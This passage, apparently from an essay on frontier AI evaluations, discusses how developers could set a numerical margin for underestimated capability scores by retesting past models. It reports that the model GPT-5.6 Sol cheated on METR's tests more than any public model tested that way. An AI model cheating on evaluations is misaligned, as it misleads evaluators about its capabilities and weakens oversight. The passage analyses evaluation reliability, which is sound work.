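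The code refers to the accuracy of earlier assessments, which a developer could use to set a numerical margin. Suppose a developer retests ten past models with better methods and finds that the original scores were too low by at most 8 points. If the next model is like the previous ten, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its score is too low by more than 8 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so a margin based on its predecessors might well have been too small.
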